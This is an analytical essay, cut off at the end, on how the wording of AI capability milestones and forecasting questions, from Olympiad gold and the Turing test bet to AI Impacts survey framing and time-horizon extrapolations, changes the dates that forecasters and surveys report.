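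### The mathematics milestones in 2026

Levermore judged 22 milestones unmet as of February 2023, and several of those verdicts are now out of date. For example, today's models almost certainly translate as well as a fluent amateur. Progress on the two mathematics milestones has differed most from what respondents expected, but neither milestone is simple to judge.

One milestone is to perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a yearly contest for North American undergraduates. The median respondent in 2016 didn't expect an even chance of this until 2051. AI systems got perfect scores on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which has similar problems, so a leading lab could surely match the best Putnam entrants within a year. That makes the milestone feasible in the survey's sense. A judge who wants a demonstration needs a marked Putnam paper from an AI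 system, and has to decide whether the students' limit of two three-hour sessions applies to it, because the milestone's wording doesn't mention time.

The other milestone is to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, including generating the theorems to prove. The median respondent gave this an even chance by 2066. Under this wording, a few spectacular successes are not enough, experts cannot guide the work, and the machine must find statements worth proving. AI proofs of famous open conjectures are far harder than the milestone requires, but people posed those conjectures, and in some cases a mathematician guided the work. A judge could reasonably call the milestone met for proving theorems and undecided for choosing which ones to prove.

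The survey's milestone was for theorems publishable in top journals "today", which fixes the standard at 2016. The milestone doesn't get harder if journals become pickier because machines produce so many proofs.

### A gold medal and the clock

Leaving the time limit out of a rule can change the date of a milestone, and it nearly did for the Olympiad. Google DeepMind's 2024 system scored 28 points, one short of that year's threshold for gold. People had translated the problems into a formal language for it, and it needed up to three days where students get four and a half hours. With one more point, it would have reached the milestone in 2024 under a rule without a time limit, but not under a rule with the students' limit.

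In 2025 DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 within the time limit, working from the problems in ordinary language, so the date for gold is the same with or without a time limit in the rule. But the date for silver is 2024 without a time limit and 2025 with one.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks a forecast of Olympiad gold by 2025 as a hit, the only hit among its five settled forecasts. It cites DeepMind's score of 35 out of 42 as evidence. The score doesn't show how long the system took, so a reader who cares about time has to check the conditions elsewhere.

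The best-known disagreement over this milestone did include the time limit. Before the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded probabilities that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before the contest it won. Christiano's was below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. Their time limit came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by a group of researchers to give the AI as much time as a student but not limit its computing power.

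The full Grand Challenge was stricter in other ways. The machine would receive the problems in a formal language and answer with proofs that a computer could check, and its code had to be public before the contest. DeepMind's and OpenAI's 2025 systems wrote ordinary prose and were not public, so they reached gold without meeting the challenge. A rule that required official grading would count DeepMind's gold but not OpenAI's, because the Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI relied on former medallists.

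The result favoured Yudkowsky, but only modestly. Both forecasters had thought the event unlikely, but he had given it a 16% chance and the other had given it 8%, so the result is evidence for his view by a factor of two.

### A question about weakly general AI

Broader milestones have more parts that can go wrong. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to those with good records, has asked since January 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. The question requires one system that can do four things:

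- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- resolve ambiguous sentences in a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

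According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met in February 2026, leaving only the Atari game. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the ambiguous sentences to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. His count is a reasonable summary of what AI can do, but it doesn't follow the question's rule, which requires a single system rather than three.

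The SAT condition may be impossible to confirm. Developers train large models on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten SAT papers, and they rarely publish a list of what they used. A model could be excellent at the exam and still break the rule. The limit was a sensible way to prevent memorised answers in 2020, but whether a model meets it now has little to do with whether it can do school mathematics.

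The Turing test condition refers to a prize that nobody awards any more. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 as "ambiguous". Another, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed to new forecasts by December 2024 but had not yet been resolved, and forecasters gave it a 60% chance. The main question only requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so a judge can still apply the condition without the prize.

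The rules, as reproduced by Our World in Data (2023), require either a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that an existing system meets all the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The official date is the first day someone publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judges rule much later.

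A developer could therefore settle the question with one announcement, but no company has much reason to make its latest model play a 1984 video game for 100 hours. Alexander quotes one of the site's top forecasters, who said in 2022 that they were more concerned with whether any AI would actually take all the tests than with whether one could. The survey's definition of "feasible" avoids this problem.

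The forecasts are consistent with such a delay. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of May 2027 in July 2025. A year later the question was still open, and the median was September 2027. The later date doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters had become more pessimistic. In 2025 they had given more than a 25% chance to dates that then passed without the question resolving, and ruling out those dates alone would have moved the median to 2028 or 2029. A median only about fourteen months ahead suggests that they expected someone to complete what the question requires fairly soon.

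The question's title has also changed from the one in an older copy, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* Anyone who quoted the forecast under that title gave readers a date for "artificial general intelligence" when the forecast was about performance on an exam, two language tests and a video game.

### Two hours with each judge

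In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine tries to pass as a person in typed conversation. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* says that for decades people considered passing nearly impossible. But Turing didn't specify how long the conversation should last or how skilled the judges should be, so a claim that a machine has passed can mean very different things.

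In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, which will go to charity. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules they agreed on. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of conversation in a single trial. The computer has to meet two conditions:

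- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- The judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking is stricter than it looks. A computer exactly as convincing as the people would be about equally likely to finish in the top or bottom half. It would pass somewhat more than half the time because ties count in its favour, but a real person in its place could easily fail too.

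The rules call for at least three trials in each session but don't say how many the computer has to pass. A computer with an even chance of passing each trial would pass at least one of three 88% of the time, and all three 13% of the time. A committee of three will write the detailed procedures, with one member for each side and a third chosen by those two. Ideally, it will set the required number of passes before anyone sees a result.

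Shorter tests have produced successes much earlier. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), a note about the bet, discusses Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose promoters announced that year that it had passed. Kurzweil rejected the claim, although accepting it would have helped his side, and posted a transcript to show how poorly the chatbot conversed. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

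The result for GPT-4.5 in March 2025 was much stronger. ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* reports that in five-minute conversations, people took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people. If it fooled each judge in the bet at the same rate, it would meet the first condition in about 82% of trials. But the bet gives each judge 24 times as long, so we can't assume the rate would hold. In two hours, an interviewer can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a new game, or watch for signs of boredom.

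In September 2025 Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance that Kurzweil wins at 85%. Metaculus forecasters expected an AI to pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test in April 2029, four years after the five-minute result. Some of that gap reflects the harder test, and some may reflect the time needed to organise one. Committee members can call for a session before 2029, but they must find the money for it.

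### From a result to a verdict

A judge can avoid most of these disputes with a fairly simple procedure, starting before the result comes in.

The judge should save the full text as it stood when people made their forecasts, including definitions, footnotes and neighbouring questions, and base the verdict only on that text, not on summaries or titles. For example, the best evidence of what "all Atari games" meant is the remark about DQN's 47%, which was in a neighbouring question.

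The person writing the rule can list the terms that someone on the losing side could dispute. In the Atari milestone, these are "all", "feasible", "professional game testers" and "game-specific knowledge". If the wording leaves out the time limit, the computing power or the number of attempts, those omissions belong on the list too.

The judge should then work out the verdict under each reading. Often the verdict is the same under all of them, so there is no need to settle which reading is correct. For example, AI won Olympiad gold in 2025 whether or not the forecast is read as imposing a time limit. When the verdicts differ, the judge should report which term causes the difference, choose the reading that forecasters most likely had in mind, and give the verdict under the alternative as well. Likewise, if the overall score for a set of forecasts depends on the reading, the judge should report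 the score under each. Levermore reported 0.21, but readers would have learned more from "between 0.21 and 0.26, depending on how the Atari and essay forecasts are read".

Finally, the result should include two dates: the best estimate of when a machine could first do the task, and when someone first demonstrated it. The gap between them depends as much on people's interest in the task as on the technology.

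| Milestone | Date achieved | Date shown |
|---|---|---|
| Beating testers on the 57 Atari games | By March 2020, and feasible somewhat earlier | March 2020 |
| Olympiad gold within the students' time limit | By July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Metaculus's weakly general AI | Possibly already | Still open in July 2026 |
| The Kapor–Kurzweil test | Unknown until someone runs a session | By the end of 2029, if at all |

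The first two rows have almost no gap because labs were eager to publish the results. For the last two, somebody has to arrange a test that has little commercial value. If a computer can fool Kapor and Kurzweil's judges in 2027 but the committee doesn't test it until 2029, a forecaster who predicted 2027 was right about the technology but two years too early under the terms of the bet.

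## How survey wording moves the expected date

People answering an ambiguous survey question usually settle on one reading without saying which, so the published date mixes answers based on different readings. The AI Impacts surveys show how much wording can matter. Since 2016, they have included two wordings of the question about human-level AI, which produced dates more than half a century apart.

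Most respondents get a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group gets one about the full automation of labour, which is reached when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions include instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

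These two events should be close together. An occupation is either one large task or a collection of smaller ones, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come at the same time as HLMI or a little earlier, but respondents have put it much later every time:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
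| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues. The dates for the fourth, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, so even the answers in the latest row are two years old.

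AI Impacts randomly assigned the questions, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs about AI. The gap must come from the questions themselves or from what people read just before them.

### How much of the gap is in the answers

AI Impacts calculates the dates in the table from three pairs of a year and a probability given by each respondent. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and then averages the curves. Half of the people asked about full automation gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead, so their curves beyond that point are extrapolations. The curves also assume that everyone expects full automation to happen eventually.

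Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that researchers were split over full automation. Many of the fitted curves put the chance of it happening by 2080 or 2100 close to zero, and many others put it close to 100%. The date of 2116 falls between the two groups' forecasts, and few people in either group would give it as their own estimate.

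The gap is still there in the raw answers, though. These are the medians from 2023:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The 69-year figure is therefore not very reliable, but researchers clearly gave different answers to the two questions, even about the next 20 years.

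### Why full automation seems further away

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the latest survey don't either. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a forum post by someone who had worked at AI Impacts, goes through the possible explanations and finds none completely satisfactory.

One explanation is that people understand "task" more narrowly than the survey intended. They may think only of mental tasks but remember that many occupations involve manual work. This can't be the main reason, because the same contradiction appears with a desk job. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years, while the median for automating the work of an AI researcher was 50 years, even though a machine that does every task better than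 people would already do that job better. More plausibly, "task" suggests something short and well specified, while "occupation" brings to mind vague responsibilities that nobody has written down.

Earlier questions may also have anchored people's answers. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for that too. In 2016 the median for this last occupation was 100 years and the median for all occupations was 90, so people seem to have roughly repeated their previous answer. Those asked about HLMI had instead just considered four of the survey's narrow milestones, most of which researchers expected within a decade or so.

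The forum post suggests a test that needs no new survey. Each person got a random selection of the narrow milestones, so some got harder ones than others. If the people who got harder milestones also gave later dates for HLMI, the examples influenced what they took "every task" to mean.

The phrase "full automation of labour" may also have made respondents think of machines actually replacing workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption, but that probably explains only part of the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts capability and adoption separately, giving a 50% chance that AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034 and a 50% chance that it does half of that work less than ten years later. The post notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most of the jobs where they were invaluable. Adoption alone could explain the survey's gap only if researchers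 expected employers to keep paying people for more than 50 years after machines became better and cheaper.

The HLMI question also includes an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which the full-automation question lacks. A war or a disaster could delay automation, but the median would move by decades only if many researchers expected a catastrophe. According to the forum post, most people probably don't read the wording that closely.

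The narrow reading of "task" and the preceding examples seem the most likely causes of the gap between the two dates, and they probably reinforced each other. If so, the HLMI date may be too early because respondents were picturing easy tasks, and the full-automation date may be too late because they had just been thinking about the hardest job they could name.

### Which date people quote

Most readers see only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives the HLMI dates of 2061 and 2047 and leaves out the full-automation dates of 2136 and 2116, though it lists framing effects among the limitations of surveys. AI Impacts also gave only the HLMI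 date when it announced its 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and admitted that this biased the figure.

Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers to both questions, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. He expects readers to remember a single headline number however the results are presented, and thinks two numbers let them choose the one they prefer. But 2073 doesn't correspond to either question the researchers were asked, and it hides that they contradicted each other. He also recommends reporting a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103, which is better. Giving both original dates would be better still, because it would show readers that the wording matters.

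Changes in the expected dates are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because they show that respondents came to expect both events sooner, however they understood the questions. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same definitions, but the expected date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. Both dates moved earlier again in 2024.

### Asking for a year or for a chance

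The way a question is asked can also change the forecast, even when the definition stays the same. In 2016, AI Impacts asked half of the HLMI group how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, and the median answer was 40. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%. If the two halves had similar and consistent views, the second median would have been 50%.

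The second group also gave a 10% chance within 20 years. If the chance keeps rising by one percentage point a year, as it does between those two answers, it reaches 50% after about 60 years. So asking for a chance instead of a year made the expected date roughly 20 years later, 2076 instead of 2056.

The same effect has appeared in every later survey that tested for it. In 2023, people who gave years put HLMI 17 years away, and people who gave chances put it 34 years away. These figures come from fitted curves, but the raw medians of 20 and 40 years have the same ratio.

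Psychologists had found similar effects before, but Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found no clear guidance on which form gives more accurate forecasts. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, they averaged the forecasts from the two forms, and AI Impacts has done so ever since.

Both effects together can make a forecast almost meaningless. In 2016, survey respondents gave a median 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years but a median 0.01% chance of full automation in the same period, a thousandfold difference between two nearly identical events.

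### An easier milestone with the same date

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers that used a less demanding definition. In the survey, "human-level machine intelligence" exists when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The machines don't have to do every task or be cheaper than people.

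The 2019 date for the easier milestone was 2060, and Zhang and colleagues got 2058 for the harder one when they applied their own calculation to the 2016 answers. An easier milestone should come sooner, so either researchers had become pessimistic enough to roughly offset the easier definition, or they had paid little attention to the definition.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the old HLMI wording again to people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the expected date moved from 2062 to 2076. That is 16 years later than the new group's date of 2060 for the easier milestone in the same survey. These results are roughly what one might expect if the definition mattered and the whole field had become more pessimistic.

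However, the move to 2076 was not statistically significant, and only 14% of the people who replied had a first degree from an Asian university, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. In 2016, researchers with Asian degrees expected HLMI in 30 years and those with North American degrees expected it in 74, so a small change in who answers can move the expected date by many years.

Researchers can clearly attribute a difference in forecasts to wording only where they randomly assigned respondents a version of the question. Surveys have randomized whether people were asked about HLMI or full automation, and whether they gave years or probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested the second comparison again. They describe the forecasts of people who gave years as 57% shorter, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, so the forecasts were about 43% shorter. The 2016 and 2019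 dates differ in survey year, respondents and definition, so the effect of wording can't be separated from the other changes.

### What the last few per cent cost

A survey can also measure the effect of a definition by giving the same people two thresholds. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and a 50% chance that within 50 years it could do 99% of them.

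The same people thought AI would be able to do 60% of tasks in 10 years. On these figures, the share of tasks that only people can do falls from 40% to 10% in the following 15 years and from 10% to 1% in the next 25, halving about every seven and a half years. If that continued, AI would take another 25 years to reach 99.9% and would never reach 100%. This is only a rough pattern from three medians, but it shows why a forecaster who takes "every task" literally might give a date in the next century.

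### A panel's forecast for every desk job

The most careful recent definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting. In April and May 2026 it asked when AGI would exist. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that

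- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by how people performed in 2025
- does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

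This definition specifies most of what the AI Impacts questions leave open, including which human is the comparison, the cost and whether physical work counts. Panellists first gave the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that this would happen. For someone who gave exactly the experts' median answers, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), in about 2057.

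A footnote on the same page gives another definition, a commercial system that beats the best human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher human standard but doesn't require the system to meet it on every task, so someone who forecast from the footnote could reasonably have given a different date.

### How much "every" explains

By November 2026, some prominent forecasters were talking about dates within the next year or two. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" (rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) in 2027. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. These dates are more than 20 years earlier than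 the panel's.

The word "every" could account for a gap of that size. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by 2035 AI has a 98% chance of mastering each of 100 occupations. If the chances were independent, AI would have only a 13% chance of mastering all 100. They are far from independent, since a system that can do 99 desk jobs can probably do the last one. But one occupation that AI is slow to master is still enough to delay the date.

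The panel's other answers support this. The same experts gave a median of 2030 for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take people eight hours, and superforecasters gave 2028. The panel put AGI about 20 years after that milestone. The word "every" doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap also covers the step from software to other kinds of work.

A looser definition can bring the expected date much closer. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026 about a system that does "a wide range" of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. But the sample was small, and these were different people surveyed five months later, so their beliefs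 may have differed too.

Definitions can't explain the shortest forecasts, however. Extreme superintelligence is harder to achieve than the panel's AGI, so anyone who expects it within a year or two must also expect AI to master every desk job at about the same time. Some short forecasts concern narrower milestones, such as the automated coder in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), but Kokotajlo and Cotra were talking about more than that. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of another group, mostly junior AI professionals, expected HLMI by 2030. If they had the usual definition in mind, they too gave an early date for AI that can do "every task".

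Asking about "every" desk job instead of "most" may well add ten years or more to a typical panellist's date. It may add only months for someone who expects AI to speed up its own development, because the same process that automates most jobs would soon automate the rest.

### Asking the same people both questions

To separate a difference of definition from a difference of belief, the same people have to forecast both versions. Here are two invented forecasters:

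| | AI masters most desk jobs | AI masters every desk job |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2029 | 2031 |
| Ben | 2032 | 2050 |

If Ana publishes only her date for "most" and Ben publishes only his for "every", they seem to disagree by 21 years. If both publish both dates, readers can see that they nearly agree about most jobs and disagree by 19 years about the last few. Ana and Ben could then discuss which jobs those are and why Ben expects them to take so long.

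How much of the 21-year gap is due to wording depends on the forecaster, because changing the definition moves Ben's date by 18 years but Ana's by only two. A report should give all four dates instead of dividing the gap into two parts.

The forum post proposes the same approach for HLMI and full automation. If people who see both questions give dates close together, the gap in the AI Impacts surveys came mostly from the context in which each group answered. If they still put full automation 50 years after HLMI, they must see a difference between tasks and occupations, and researchers can ask them what it is. Some people should still get only one question, since seeing both may prompt people to make their answers agree. The order should also be random, in case the first answer anchors the second.

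The Forecasting Research Institute could easily test the effect of wording because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In spring 2026, it repeated a question from the previous summer and could match the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters across the two surveys. It could keep its AGI definition and add a version that replaces "every" occupation with "most". If the median for the new version were about 2032, the panel would differ from the short-term forecasters mainly over the last occupations, whereas a median of 2045 would mean that they disagree about AI progress in general.

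## How definitions move extrapolated dates

Some forecasters extend a measured trend instead of asking people for a date. Definitions still matter, but their effect is easier to calculate. Suppose the time horizon is $h_0$ today and has a *doubling time* of $D$ months, so that after $t$ months it is $h_0 \times 2^{t/D}$. It reaches a required horizon $H$ after $D \log_2(H/h_0)$ months. If someone makes the requirement $k$ times as long, the wait becomes

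$$D \log_2\frac{kH}{h_0} = D \log_2\frac{H}{h_0} + D \log_2 k$$

The stricter definition therefore delays the date by

$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2 k$$

Doubling the requirement delays the extrapolated date by one doubling time, and making it a thousand times stricter delays it by about ten, regardless of how good AI is today or how far away the target is.

The table uses the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, and METR's earlier estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025:

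| Change | $k$ | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% (Claude Opus 4.5's horizons) | 10.7 | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% (GPT-5's horizons) | 5.5 | 2.5 | 9 months | 17 months |
| A work month (167 hours) instead of 27 hours | 6.2 | 2.6 | 9½ months | 18 months |
| A work year (2,000 hours) instead of a work month | 12 | 3.6 | 13 months | 25 months |
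| Maintainers' times instead of contractors' | 5 to 18 | 2.3 to 4.2 | 8 to 15 months | 16 to 29 months |
| An error in the human times | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4 months | 8 months |

The error in the last row is ErnestScribbler's estimate. At the faster rate, it makes any date uncertain by about four months each way.

When a definition is stricter in several ways, the factors multiply and the delays add up. For the milestone "AI can do a month of software work", the 50% horizon reaches a work month around September 2027 if it starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and grows at the faster rate. Requiring 80% success adds a year if Opus 4.5's ratio holds. Using the times of people who already know the code adds another 8 to 15 months, which puts the date between May and December 2029. At the slower rate, the loose definition is met in mid-2028 and the strict one in 2031 or 2032. Defining a month as 730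 calendar hours instead of 167 working hours would delay the date by about eight months at the faster rate.

The extrapolated date also depends on the starting point. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, or more than a year of progress at the faster rate. A line fitted to many models is a safer starting point than the estimate for the latest model.

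### Where the rule breaks down

The $D$ in the formula is the doubling time over the period between meeting the easier requirement and meeting the stricter one, and that period is usually in the future. Growth rates have already changed once. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, describes a switch from roughly 3.3-fold growth a year to tenfold from 2024 on. It attributes the faster pace largely to companies scaling up reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and predicts a return to the old pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their computing. Two years at the fast rate would still leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, or two years ahead of it. The slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's figures by November 2026.

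The rule also assumes that horizons at different reliability levels grow at the same rate. Readers of that post noticed that 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier, slower growth while 50% horizons kept climbing, but the 80% horizons jumped soon afterwards. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon nearly matched the 50% horizon that Opus 4.5 had reached less than five months earlier. The formula would have predicted a wait of nine to twelve months, about twice the actual delay.

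The gap between reliability levels can also be much wider than in the table. For software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If the horizons were a work year and an eight-hour day, $k$ would be 250. The stricter standard would then be met about two and a half years later, even at the faster rate.

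A bigger problem is that the trend may come from the wrong tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says most tasks behind the original trend took contractors eight hours or less. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up in several measures around 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates on the company's own research tasks. These rates imply a 50% horizon of roughly 2 hours 15 minutes in October 2026, doubling about every five months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a work month after 6.2 doublings, or 31 months, around May 2029. METR's figures gave September 2027. A forecast of "a month of work" that doesn't specify the tasks could mean either date.

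For some requirements, such as choosing good research questions or coping with vague instructions, nobody has a long series of measurements of AI performance, so there is no $k$ to put into the formula. Forecasters have to guess how many months these requirements add, and one well-known forecast includes such guesses.

### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading AI company in early 2027 and then speeds up AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain the scenario's dates in *Timelines Forecast*. Their milestone is the *superhuman coder*. An AI system qualifies if the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as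 the company's best engineer. The tasks include programming experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

Thirty times as many workers at 30 times the speed can do 900 times as much work. A company with 200 engineers would have 6,000 agents, which could do as much coding as 180,000 copies of its best engineer.

That doesn't mean a project would finish 900 times sooner. Suppose an engineer has 900 one-hour jobs. If the jobs are independent, 30 agents can do 30 each, at two minutes a job, and finish in an hour. If each job needs the result of the one before, only one agent can work at a time, and the jobs take 30 hours. For a project in which a share $s$ of the work has to happen in sequence,

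$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{s}{30} + \dfrac{1-s}{900}}$$

The project goes about 230 times as fast if a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence, and 58 times as fast if half does. Writing code faster also doesn't shorten the experiments, so a training run that needs a week on the company's hardware still takes a week. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 8.5, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5.

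The 5% limit makes the milestone depend partly on the company's wealth. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing and has 500 engineers could spend about $33,000 a year on each of its 15,000 agents. If it doubled its computing budget, agents that cost twice as much would also qualify, even though AI had not become better or cheaper.

### From a definition to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The simpler one starts from the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes in March 2025, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It also requires an estimate of the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work (250 hours), and Lifland's was ten years (20,000 hours).

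Lifland thought that a time horizon of six months would be enough for the milestone if it were measured on real work and timed against the best engineers. He raised the requirement to ten years to allow for METR's tasks and its way of timing people. If the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months, that 20-fold increase delays the extrapolated date by 19 months.

The choice of 80% reliability was also a judgement, made partly because METR reports horizons at that level. If AI's skills were as even as those of human engineers, slightly under 50% would be enough, but the models of the time were so uneven that they might have needed more than 90%. The forecast assumes that 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so choosing 50% would have brought the date forward by about ten months.

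They then added four months for agents to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release. Four months is short for a 900-fold increase in output. They first estimated that agents would take 6.9 months to become 30 times cheaper and faster than people, based on past falls in prices, but shortened this because METR's agents were already well ahead of people on both cost and speed. Becoming 30 times cheaper in 6.9 months would require costs to halve about every six weeks. Costs on ARC-AGI-1 fell even faster, but they were an unusual case.

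The most important assumption is the shape of the growth. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay exponential and another 45% that it would be *superexponential*, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. He gave the last 10% to slowing growth, with each doubling taking 10% longer. These are the dates that the authors' median inputs give in each case:

| Growth | 250 hours required | 20,000 hours required |
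|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Exponential | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Slowing | Mid-2031 | 2039 |

Making the requirement 80 times stricter delays the extrapolated date by about eight months if growth is superexponential, more than two years if it is exponential, and eight years if it is slowing. In the superexponential case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The horizon would pass any length by the end of 2028, so the exact requirement would have little effect on the date.

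The authors' simulation also lets AI speed up AI research along the way, which the table leaves out. That speedup is probably the main reason Lifland's published median from this method, August 2027, was earlier than every date in the right-hand column.

Early evidence went against the superexponential curve. After GPT-5's release, a commenter on tdo's thread pointed out that the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Opus 4.5's was only 27 minutes in November 2025. Mythos Preview then reached about four hours in April 2026, so although the curve was several times too high at the end of 2025, it was only about four months early.

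### Guessing the gaps

The authors' other method starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems, and adds a number of months for each ability still missing. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. All the figures are medians, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
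|---|---|---|---|
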